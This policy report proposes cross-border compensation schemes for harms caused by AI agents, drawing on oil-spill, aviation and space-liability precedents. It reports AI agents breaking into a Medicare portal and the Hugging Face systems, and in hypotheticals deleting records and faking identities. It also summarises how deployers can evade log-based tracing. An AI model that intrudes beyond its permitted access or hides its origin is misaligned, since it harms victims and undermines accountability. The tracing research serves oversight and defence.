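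Channelling liability to the developer is harder when it publishes a model's weights and anyone can run a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer trace how people use the model, and that users can remove any labels the developer adds to the model's output. Making the developer pay for every loss would give victims a solvent defendant, but the developer earns nothing from most copies and cannot switch them off.

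Commercial intermediaries are more suitable targets for claims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that distributors, cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that fine-tune models (train them further for a particular use) could be liable for foreseeable harm from missing or defective safeguards. A fund could channel claims to the company that offered the copy of the model as a service or, if no company did, to the deployer. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people who run them will have rented it from a cloud provider that knows who paid. Someone who runs a smaller model on a home computer leaves no such payment record, so channelling cannot help that person's victims.

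### Can anyone trace an agent?

A no-fault fund can pay a victim once it knows that an AI agent caused the loss. To recover the money, it also has to connect the agent's action to a model, a deployer and perhaps a particular user.

Most agents do little to identify themselves. At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents in the index published stable names and internet addresses that a website could check. Six imitated ordinary browser traffic. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed each request cryptographically, so a website could confirm its source with a published key. Even that signature identifies only the product, not the customer using it.

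A name in a log proves even less about who sent an agent. In an imagined case in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a network's logs show an intruder calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". Anthropic may not have sent it, since one person might have tricked another company's model into starting 15 copies of an open model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that if somebody can fake an agent's identity, the people the agent affects cannot tell which system they are dealing with.

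Researchers have proposed secure digital identities for agents, but a November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether they would work at scale. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a national identity layer for agents in China, argues that being able to observe an agent is not enough when it causes legal harm. Investigators also need a reliable way to trace the action to a legally responsible person, with due process controlling who may do so.

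The best evidence is usually the activity log kept by the company that hosts the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers record the instructions an agent received, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, its actions, the exact model version, the time, and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. Such records can be precise enough to identify the models involved. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could attribute much of the activity to an unreleased research model and name a second model that was involved.

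But logs are often deleted too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. OpenAI took about 53 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, so if a customer had been running that agent under a 30-day rule, the log would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

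### Finding the account behind an agent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to connect an agent to a customer's account. An authorised body, such as the police, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks companies that host models to search their logs from around that time. If the text appears in a session, the host can look up the account.

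A random reference code is enough when the deployer is not trying to hide. In the tests, a search found every code that had reached the model. Any text long enough to be unique can serve as the code, so a victim might not need to plant anything. For example, the Hamburg clinic could supply a line from the patient's file that its server had sent to the agent, if the host still had the log.

A deployer who expects this can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, so the researchers also tested signals that survive rewording, such as a combination of tone and topic. In simulated conversations with five signals, where a match required at least three, they found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. At a large company with 10,000 conversations running at the time, that error rate would produce about 150 false matches along with the right one.

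A stricter test, which required at least six of nine signals, found 79% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others, or 20 out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, running it twice with fresh signals would leave less than one false match on average but find the right account only about 62% of the time. Such a match is enough to start an investigation, but a fund should not demand repayment from a company on that evidence alone.

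Determined deployers can evade the search more effectively by rewriting messages to remove the signals. When they knew the full list of possible signals, rewriting cut the hit rate in the five-signal test from 96.4% to 19.2%. But in a test with nine signals, the search still found 84.7% of the conversations after rewriting, which also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers that a fraudster's agent might need. The method does not work on models that people run on their own computers, because no host has a log.

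### Incident reports and missing logs

Public databases of AI incidents are little use for deciding claims. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and leave out logs and technical details. Compulsory reporting to a regulator could be more useful, particularly if it made companies tell a fund about an incident before most victims had noticed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office will receive reports of serious incidents and supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

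The AI Act will also require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems, generally for at least six months. But the EU postponed this duty in 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, it now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Even then, it may not cover a general-purpose agent like the one in the Hamburg case.

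A fund could set its own rule, such as requiring members to keep logs for two years and freeze them as soon as anyone reports a loss. If a member could not produce a log, the fund would presume that its agent had caused the loss. The claimant would first need some independent evidence of a connection, such as traffic from that company's servers. Otherwise, anyone with a loss could blame any company that had deleted its logs. Storing two years of conversations creates a privacy risk, which companies could reduce by encrypting the logs and letting investigators open only the sessions that match a claim.

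### Deciding claims in bulk

The Vaccine Injury Table relies mostly on timing, but an AI agent's log can often provide more direct evidence. A fund could presume causation if the log shows that an agent had access to an account and that money left the account during the session without the owner's approval. The list of presumptions should describe actions and losses, not name models, because developers replace models every few months.

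Fixed awards suit cases where many people suffer the same kind of loss. When one faulty model does the same thing to thousands of people, their claims will be unusually alike. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of an AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Sampling has become riskier since the UNCC used it. A reviewer who opens 1,000 files learns little if claimants can fake a convincing receipt, bank statement or photograph in seconds. An AI fund should therefore match claims against records from banks, payment companies and other third parties wherever it can. It could still use samples to check how often those matches are wrong.

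### What should a levy measure?

Politicians have started to discuss levies on AI companies, mostly to help people who lose their jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives that would tax the companies on revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process. PYMNTS describes another proposal to tax companies that operate data centres. A compensation fund would need far less money but would face the same choice of what to tax.

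Revenue is the simplest base for a charge, because accountants already audit it. It is also harder to shift abroad than profit, the base of the corporate income tax. A law professor in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* calls that tax a failure for large multinationals. If AI companies had combined revenue of €80 billion from model use, a charge of 0.05% would raise €40 million. The AI Daily Brief reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has floated a 3% levy on such revenue, which would raise €2.4 billion from the same companies.

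A revenue levy collects nothing from free models or from agents that a company runs for itself. This is a serious gap because OpenAI was running the agents internally in both the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions.

A levy on tokens could cover internal use, and hosts already count tokens to bill their customers. But token counts are a poor measure of risk. If one company processes 900 trillion tokens at €1 per million and another processes 100 trillion at €9 per million, each earns €900 million. A token levy would charge the first company nine times as much, even if its model only summarises emails while the other company's model transfers money.

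Computing power is the closest equivalent to oil, since data centres are large and hard to hide. A charge on it would also cover people who run open models on rented machines. Critics quoted by PYMNTS call a computing tax too blunt. It would tax weather forecasting at the same rate as an AI agent with access to bank accounts, unless data centre operators could tell the two apart.

The best starting point is probably a charge on revenue from model use and on the tokens that large developers process internally. Rented computing power could be added later if open models turned out to cause many of the losses.

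### Insurers, local offices and untraced agents

Layered cover needs an insurer to pay first. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mentioned nor priced the risk, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Insurers have begun to exclude that risk. Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions mean, and notes that one of the new optional clauses in America defines generative AI as any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A law that required insurance would therefore also have to set minimum policy wording.

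Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and people at AI companies, think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry shares data and sets standards. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that insurers could use interaction logs to set premiums, charging less for systems with better safeguards. That would also give deployers a reason to keep logs.

Local claims offices would be fairly easy to set up, because consumer agencies or existing insurance bureaux could run them. Green Card bureaux owe money to one another, but debts for AI harms would run mostly one way. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 21 came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, so most countries' offices would pay claims and then wait for two countries to repay them. A common fund that gave the offices money in advance would avoid this problem.

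A guarantee fund for untraced AI agents is harder to design than one for untraced drivers. A pedestrian in a hit-and-run can usually show that a vehicle was involved, but a business that finds its files deleted may not know whether an AI agent or a human hacker did it. If the fund accepted every such claim, AI companies would pay for attacks by human hackers, but requiring proof that an AI agent was responsible would leave many genuine victims with nothing.

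Trout and colleagues say insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, which includes fraud. A guarantee fund should probably start by covering large events in which investigators find technical signs of an AI agent, such as traces of its instructions on a server, and exclude scams in which AI only helped write the messages.

### One incident, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian market research firm runs an agent that collects business data. The agent breaks into an invoicing app and deletes the records of 40,000 self-employed people in five European countries. They cannot claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover data used for work.

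The fund declares a covered incident and sets three fixed awards. A payment company's records show how many invoices each person usually sent, so people don't have to prove an exact loss and can't gain by exaggerating it.

| Loss | People | Award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few invoices to write again | 30,000 | €200 | €6 million |
| Several weeks of records | 9,000 | €1,500 | €13.5 million |
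| Most of a year's records | 1,000 | €10,000 | €10 million |
| All | 40,000 | | €29.5 million |

People claim through an office in their own country. The €200 awards have to be almost automatic, because at the UNCC's average cost per claim, deciding these claims would cost nearly as much as paying them. The app has a list of its customers, so the offices could write to all 30,000 and ask only for bank details.

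The firm's compulsory insurance pays the first €20 million. An industry pool, which can provide up to €40 million for one incident, pays the remaining €9.5 million. If the firm was careless, for example by turning off a safeguard, the pool can then try to recover that sum from it. If the firm has only €3 million of its own, the other companies in the pool will bear at least €6.5 million.

Nobody knows the final total of valid claims at first. Suppose a fund has €60 million and victims are still coming forward, so claims could reach €120 million. The fund could start by paying each person 50% of their award, then pay the rest once it was sure it had enough money. If claims stopped at €29.5 million, the first payments would total €14.75 million and the second would cover the other half.

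The scheme could instead protect the smallest claims. If the mix of losses stayed the same, paying all the €200 awards in full would use €24.4 million of the €60 million. Everyone else would then receive about 37% of their award, so a person with a €10,000 award would get roughly €3,700 instead of the €5,000 they would get under an equal reduction. An equal reduction seems fairer here, because losing €100 of a €200 award will rarely ruin anyone.

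If nobody can trace the agent, though, there is no insurer to pay the first €20 million and nobody to pursue afterwards. This could happen if its deployer ran a downloaded model on servers rented with a stolen card.

| | Insurance pays | Pool pays | Share of award | A €1,500 award becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer known, €29.5 million of claims | €20 million | €9.5 million | 100% | €1,500 |
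| Deployer known, €120 million of claims | €20 million | €40 million | 50% | €750 |
| Deployer untraced, €29.5 million of claims | €0 | €29.5 million | 100% | €1,500 |
| Deployer untraced, €120 million of claims | €0 | €40 million | 33% | €500 |

If nobody finds the deployer in the smaller event, victims still receive the same amount, but the pool pays about three times as much. Victims still need evidence that an AI agent deleted the records, and it has to come from the app's own servers. Deployers would also have a reason to hide, since the pool would pay their victims anyway. The pool should therefore spend some of its money on tracing agents, and a deployer that conceals its role should lose any limit on its liability.

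### Wrong medical advice

A health chatbot may give bad advice to people in dozens of countries without taking any action itself. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds one on an open model from the United States. The company is the obvious party to sue, but the model developer's responsibility is unsettled. The law also differs between countries. India's consumer protection law is broad enough to cover chatbots that give medical advice, but it excludes free services, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026). A patient there who paid even a small subscription might have a claim, but one who used the free version might not.

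Causation is the main difficulty, because the harm a chatbot causes depends on what people would have done without it, which logs don't record. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people with a serious illness to wait before seeing a doctor. All of them wait, and 50 die. If they had all seen one immediately, 40 would have died, which suggests that the advice caused ten deaths, or 20% of the total. But perhaps half of them would have waited anyway. In that case, about 25 of those 500 would have died without the chatbot, along with 20 of the other 500, so the chatbot caused only five deaths, or 10%.

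A no-fault fund for all bad medical advice would pay mostly for illnesses that had other causes. Such a fund could work for a specific, documented fault. If, for nine days, one version of a chatbot recommended ten times the right dose of a particular drug, the fund could list that version, the drug, the dates and the injuries that an overdose causes. If a patient had a saved conversation and hospital records, the fund would then presume that the advice caused the injury. Other patients would still need to show that the product was defective or the company careless, but rules that make companies disclose their evidence would help them.

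### Bias and misinformation

When an AI system is biased, a company may be able to identify the people harmed, but nobody may be able to tell how much each of them lost. Suppose employers in several countries use a hiring tool that marks women down. Ten thousand women apply, and 100 more of them would have been hired without the bias. If each lost job was worth €20,000, the total loss is €2 million, or €200 per woman on average. A fund could pay each woman €200, but 9,900 of them would be compensated for jobs they would not have got, and the other 100 would each receive €19,800 less than they lost.

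European law offers these women little compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision, but does not guarantee them any money, as *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out. It adds that data protection law provides for compensation, but only when the harm comes from processing personal data. *What Comes After Harm?* also warns that compensation alone does not fix design flaws, so the same harm can happen again. Future applicants would benefit more if a regulator could order the company to stop selling the tool until it had fixed the bias. Compensation makes sense as an addition when somebody can prove that they lost a particular job.

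A fund is even less suitable for misinformation. If false AI-generated stories make voters distrust an election, the harm falls on everyone in the country, including people who never read them, so there is no sensible way to list the victims or calculate an award. The law professor Sarah Polcz argued on a Tax Notes podcast that private lawsuits deal with specific victims and wrongdoers, while many of generative AI's harms affect a whole society and need a society-wide tool, such as tax. Money from such a tax could pay for election monitoring or local journalism, though spending it well would be politically difficult.

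A false statement about a named person is different because it has an identifiable victim. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Someone in his position might want a fast correction more than a payment, but a fund could not order a correction.

### A catastrophe larger than any fund

The illustrative scheme makes €60 million available for one incident. If an AI agent disabled power grids in several countries and caused €100 billion of damage, that money would cover 0.06% of the losses, and a €10,000 award would be reduced to €6. A fund as large as America's $16 billion nuclear scheme would still leave most of the damage unpaid.

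Trout and colleagues think disasters in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them, while governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger. They estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using AI.

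*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks. They could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Governments would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, as nuclear operators have done. If they refused, governments could threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly, probably at higher prices. Members of a mutual would pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety. Those checks could be worthwhile even if the mutual could cover only a small part of the worst losses.

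After a disaster on this scale, people would need electricity, medicine and cash within days, and governments can provide these without deciding who caused the disaster. A compensation body could help by registering losses early and sending everyone in the affected area a small fixed payment from public money. Assessing each person's full loss would take years and produce awards that nobody could pay. For the most extreme risks, such as an engineered pandemic that killed many millions of people, there might be no working fund and few surviving relatives to make claims. Governments can deal with those risks only beforehand, through safety rules, inspections and limits on what companies may build or release.

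## Who could set up a cross-border scheme, and would states and companies join?

Governments or companies would have to agree to a scheme like the one for the deleted invoices, which had compulsory insurance, an industry pool and a claims office in each victim's country. The UN Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) within months of the Gulf War, but most large AI developers are American or Chinese, and the United States and China could each use their Security Council veto to block a similar body for AI. Other schemes have come from treaties, agreements between companies, one government's claim against another, and voluntary donations.

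### Treaties that waited for members

Ships carry acids, fertilisers and liquefied gas as well as oil. In 1996 governments adopted a convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) to pay for accidents with these cargoes. They revised it in 2010, and it will enter into force on 29 November 2027, 31 years after they first adopted it.

The convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) closely follows the oil treaties, according to *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The shipowner's insurer pays first. A fund financed by companies that receive these cargoes then pays further compensation, up to a combined total of SDR 250 million (about $360 million) per incident.

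The convention was delayed mostly by paperwork. Each government had to report how much of this cargo its companies received. Crude oil arrives at a few terminals, but the 1996 text also imposed charges on chemicals in drums and containers, which go to a great many businesses. Maritime Review describes the arrangements for collecting the figures as poorly defined. The 2010 revision removed the charges on packaged goods, but reporting cargo still slowed governments down, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *The HNS Convention* (2026). An AI treaty that charged by tokens or computing power could be delayed in the same way, which is another reason to start by charging based on revenue.

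To enter into force, the HNS Convention needed twelve member states, including four with large merchant fleets, and the members together had to account for at least 40 million tonnes of chargeable cargo a year. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together in April 2026, which brought the number to twelve. The convention's status page gives their combined cargo for 2025 as 49,484,117 tonnes. Finland joined in June. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

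Ratifying together probably helped, because the first members of a small fund pay the most. If a chemical accident cost the HNS fund £100 million, its members' companies would owe

£100,000,000 ÷ 49,484,117 = £2.02 a tonne.

The oil companies in the 1992 Fund, which together account for 1.44 billion tonnes of oil, would owe about 7 pence a tonne for the same sum. A government with a big chemical industry therefore has a good reason to let its neighbours join first, and those neighbours have the same reason to wait.

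A 2009 aviation convention has fared even worse. After the September 11 attacks, insurers sharply cut the cover they sold airlines for harm that hijackers caused to people on the ground, and governments had to step in. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) then negotiated the convention, which would make airlines liable for such attacks up to a limit. Above that limit, an international fund would pay, using money from charges on passengers and freight.

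ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009) needs 35 ratifications to take effect, from states whose airports together had at least 750 million departing passengers in the previous year. The Centre for International Law's *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* listed it as not in force in August 2026. The passenger threshold would ensure the convention's fund had enough passengers to charge, but dozens of small countries can't bring the treaty into force without some large ones. By 2009 airlines could again buy much of the insurance they had lost, so few governments can have felt any urgency to ratify.

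A treaty can take less time than this. Governments adopted the first oil fund convention in 1971, four years after a major spill, and the fund was operating by 1978. In the meantime, the companies had their own scheme.

### What the tanker owners promised

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its whole cargo onto English and French coasts. The law on who should pay was unclear and slow. While governments discussed changing it, seven large oil companies drafted an agreement called TOVALOP, under which tanker owners accepted strict liability for oil spills up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage.

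Tanker owners set up ITOPF to run the scheme. ITOPF's history, *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), dates the agreement to January 1969. The agreement took full effect that October, when its members owned half the world's tanker tonnage, and six months later its members owned 80%.

Tanker owners had commercial reasons to join. The seven companies owned much of the oil that went by sea, so independent owners needed their business. The owners' insurers agreed to cover claims under TOVALOP. According to UK P&I Club's *TOVALOP* (1996), some ports also required a TOVALOP certificate before a tanker could load or discharge, and a standard charter clause had the owner guarantee that the ship was in the scheme. If the industry had done nothing, governments might have written stricter rules.

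In the first version of the agreement, owners promised only to remove the oil themselves or to repay governments' reasonable clean-up costs, so a Cornish hotel that lost its summer guests would have got nothing. In 1978 the owners rewrote the agreement to match the main terms of the Civil Liability Convention, which also covers private losses.

In 1971 oil companies added a second layer of compensation, CRISTAL, funded by cargo owners. They did so because people harmed by spills were "sometimes unable to recover adequate compensation", according to the preamble of Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*.

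TOVALOP also avoided the problem that drives the safest companies out of a voluntary fund. Each owner promised to pay for its own spills and bought its own insurance, so a careful owner did not have to pay an equal share of a careless one's bills. Only CRISTAL pooled costs, and it covered only those beyond the first layer of compensation.

TOVALOP and CRISTAL were meant to be temporary, but they lasted more than 25 years because governments were slow to ratify the treaties. In November 1996 the tanker owners voted to end TOVALOP the following February, and CRISTAL ended on the same day. Knott (1997) reported in *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* that TOVALOP's members then owned 97% of tanker tonnage. An IMO official told him that the industry considered both schemes redundant because the Civil Liability Convention covered more and more countries.

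But 58 of IMO's 155 member countries had not adopted that convention. The insurance firm Sedgwick warned that after a spill in one of them, the owner and its insurers might "walk away" and leave the government to pursue a wrecked ship and a company with no assets. Many in the industry hoped this risk would push the remaining countries to ratify. This may have been sensible, but the people living on those coasts had no vote on it. An AI company could withdraw a promise to pay just as easily, unless the agreement required long notice and still covered incidents from before the company left.

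### One government against another

Victims don't need to find a foreign company or a foreign court if their government takes up their claim. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. A state also counts as a launching state if a private company uses its territory or launch site, so it can owe compensation for damage done by that company's rocket.

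On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, crashed in northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris over 124,000 square kilometres. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered an estimated 0.1% of the power source, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Canadian government history.

Canada asked for about C$6 million. *After the Fall* recounts that it claimed only the extra costs of the search, leaving out what it would have paid its staff anyway, and did not ask for interest. Canada filed the claim in March 1979, and negotiations began almost a year later. After three sessions, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The protocol published by the Government of Canada (1981) calls this "full and final settlement", and the Soviet Union never expressly accepted liability.

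Canada and the Soviet Union settled just over three years after the crash, which is quick for a cross-border dispute. The case was also about as easy as such cases get, because everybody knew whose satellite it was and a treaty made fault irrelevant. Canada still recovered only half of a modest claim. If the debris had injured a trapper, he would have had to rely on officials in Ottawa to press his case or sue in a Soviet court.

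No treaty requires a state to pay for harm caused by AI systems developed on its territory. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies, for companies acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. If an intelligence service ordered a company's AI agent to break into a foreign ministry, its state would be responsible. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during a research task, nothing suggested that the American government had told it to.

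A government can be responsible for its own failure to control a company. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) argues that by the end of the 1940s international law clearly required states to prevent activities on their territory from harming other states. In the best-known early case, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington state, and Canada paid the United States $428,000. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to take proper care in regulating private companies' greenhouse gas emissions.

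This duty requires only reasonable care, so Australia would have to show that the American government knew or should have known about the danger and did too little to prevent it. It would need a court or tribunal that the United States had accepted, as Canada accepted arbitration over the smelter. Australia would also have to be willing to sue its closest military ally over a statistics portal. If the agent had not been traced, Australia might not know which government to blame. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction.

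The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has tried to get around the difficulty of states suing each other. In 2006 it adopted principles on who should bear the loss when a hazardous activity in one country causes damage in another. Each government should make sure that victims get prompt and adequate compensation, whether or not they are its own citizens. It should:

- make the operator liable without proof of fault
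- require the operator to have insurance or other financial security
- set up industry-wide funds where appropriate
- find additional money if all this is not enough

These principles briefly describe layered cover, and a government could write them into its AI law now. It doesn't have to, because the UN General Assembly commended them to governments but never turned them into a treaty. The commission also limited its work to activities with physical consequences. That clearly includes a chemical plant that poisons a river, but probably not an AI agent that sends €900 to the wrong account. Lawyers could argue at length over whether it includes the Hamburg patient, whose physical injury began with a change to a database.

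### Paying without admitting liability

Governments of rich countries have resisted any legal duty to pay for climate damage. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. They have been more willing to give money voluntarily. In 2022 they agreed to create a Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, and they formally established it in November 2023, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026).

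Several governments immediately pledged money to the UN's loss and damage fund for climate harms. By late 2025 pledges had reached around $800 million, and the fund had received roughly half. Climate damage is estimated to cost poorer countries hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In November 2025, three years after the decision to create it, the fund invited countries to apply for a first $250 million, with the earliest grants planned for 2026. The money goes to countries for projects and programmes, so a family that loses its house in a cyclone has no individual claim.

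The Adaptation Fund, an older UN climate fund that pays for projects such as flood defences, shows how hard it is to rely on pledges. It missed its $300 million annual target in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The fund also receives 2% of the proceeds from an international carbon trading scheme. That share has raised $222 million without anyone having to pledge it, but donors have pledged $1.9 billion, according to Thwaites. The income from an automatic charge also depends on the market it draws on, and the price of those carbon credits collapsed in the early 2010s.

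A voluntary fund for AI harms would be easy to announce. A few governments and companies could put in €20 million, without admitting fault, to make hardship payments to people whose attacker nobody can trace. But they would have no obligation to contribute again the next year.

### Where AI diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to mention cross-border AI harm in declarations. In the Paris Call, agreed at a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, policymakers recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". They say this is needed to protect those affected and give AI companies legal certainty. The declaration does not create a fund, set a liability standard or give a deadline for agreeing on either.

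The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

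Google does sign some voluntary pledges. In early December it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia in endorsing ten principles for responsible AI development, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Governments are also selective about what they sign. In September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, but France did not join them (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Seven weeks later France organised the Paris Call.

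On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year may be enough to agree on a set of principles, but the first oil spill compensation fund took about seven years to go from adoption to operation, and it dealt with a much simpler industry.

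The UN could host the discussion through its scientific panel on AI or its regular dialogue on AI governance. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that the UN could at least broker agreements between countries whose rules on responsibility for cross-border harm now differ. Oweke used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, where many of the victims but few of the defendants would be based.

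The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with risks from autonomous agents. Some members of the European Parliament disagree. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that the centre-right member Axel Voss had joined Socialist and Green colleagues in pointing to gaps in the law after the agent incidents. Voss led the Parliament's work on the abandoned liability directive, so he may have some influence on the centre-right. The Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but the fines go to public funds rather than to victims.

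Australia is planning standards for AI companies in response to the Medicare intrusion there, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Safety standards might prevent another intrusion, but Services Australia would need a separate right to compensation if the standards failed.

### Starting without Washington or Beijing

| Route | Example | How long it took | Who pays |
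|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Hazardous cargoes at sea | 31 years from adoption to entry into force | Shipowners' insurers, then cargo receivers |
| Treaty | Attacks on aircraft | Not in force after 17 years | Airlines, then a charge on passengers and freight |
| Industry agreement | TOVALOP | 9 months from agreement to full effect | Tanker owners and their insurers |
| Claim between states | Cosmos 954 | 3 years from crash to settlement | The Soviet government |
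| Voluntary payments | Loss and damage fund | 3 years from decision to first call for applications | Donor governments |

A small group could start soonest with an agreement like TOVALOP. Companies that host AI models would promise to pay for listed losses, such as deleted records and misdirected payments, caused by agents on their servers. They would pay up to a fixed limit, and victims would not have to prove fault. Each company would carry its own insurance for these payments, and would have to keep logs and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes with victims. The promise would bind the company wherever the victim lived, so it could cover people whose governments had not signed any agreement.

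An AI scheme would probably take longer than nine months, because the tanker owners already had insurers who knew their ships, while insurers are still adding exclusions for AI. A first agreement might have to start with a limit of a few million euros per incident and raise it later.

Companies would join if they lost business by staying out. Governments that signed the Paris Call could choose to buy AI services only from members, and banks and hospitals could ask for a certificate before letting an agent into their systems. Microsoft, which signed the call and hosts other companies' models, could require a certificate from its cloud customers, much as the oil companies required one from tanker owners. Without such pressure, the scheme might attract only careful companies.

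The same governments could then add a second layer by treaty. They should avoid ICAO's mistake and let it start with perhaps five members and no minimum market share. If AI companies earn €80 billion a year worldwide and a quarter of that comes from customers in the member countries, a 0.2% charge on those sales would raise

€20 billion × 0.002 = €40 million a year,

enough to fill the pool in the invoice example. Google and Meta would pay it on their sales there whether or not they liked the scheme. The charge would be four times the rate needed if every country took part, but at €2 for every €1,000 of sales it is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market. A country like Sierra Leone would contribute almost nothing and its residents could still claim, as Trinidad and Tobago's could after the Gulfstream spill.

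The international oil funds are a good precedent for going ahead without the two largest powers. The United States never joined them, and mainland China accepts the treaty on shipowners' liability but not the 1992 Fund, yet that Fund has 123 members. Its members can require insurance for tankers that visit their ports, whereas members of an AI scheme could only set conditions for selling to their residents.

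The American government might also treat the charge as a tax on American companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital firms after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Members would be in a stronger position if they acted together, charged domestic and foreign companies the same rate, and spent the money only on claims.

Even if all this worked, large gaps would remain. A developer with no customers in the member countries would have no reason to pay or to hand over its logs. The companies' promise would not cover models that people download and run on their own machines, including the many good Chinese ones. The treaty pool could pay some people harmed by those models, but only if they lived in a member country and could show that an AI agent was responsible. If Kenya had not joined, and an unidentified agent on a private server in another non-member country wiped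 a Nairobi shopkeeper's accounts, the shopkeeper would get nothing from the companies or the pool.
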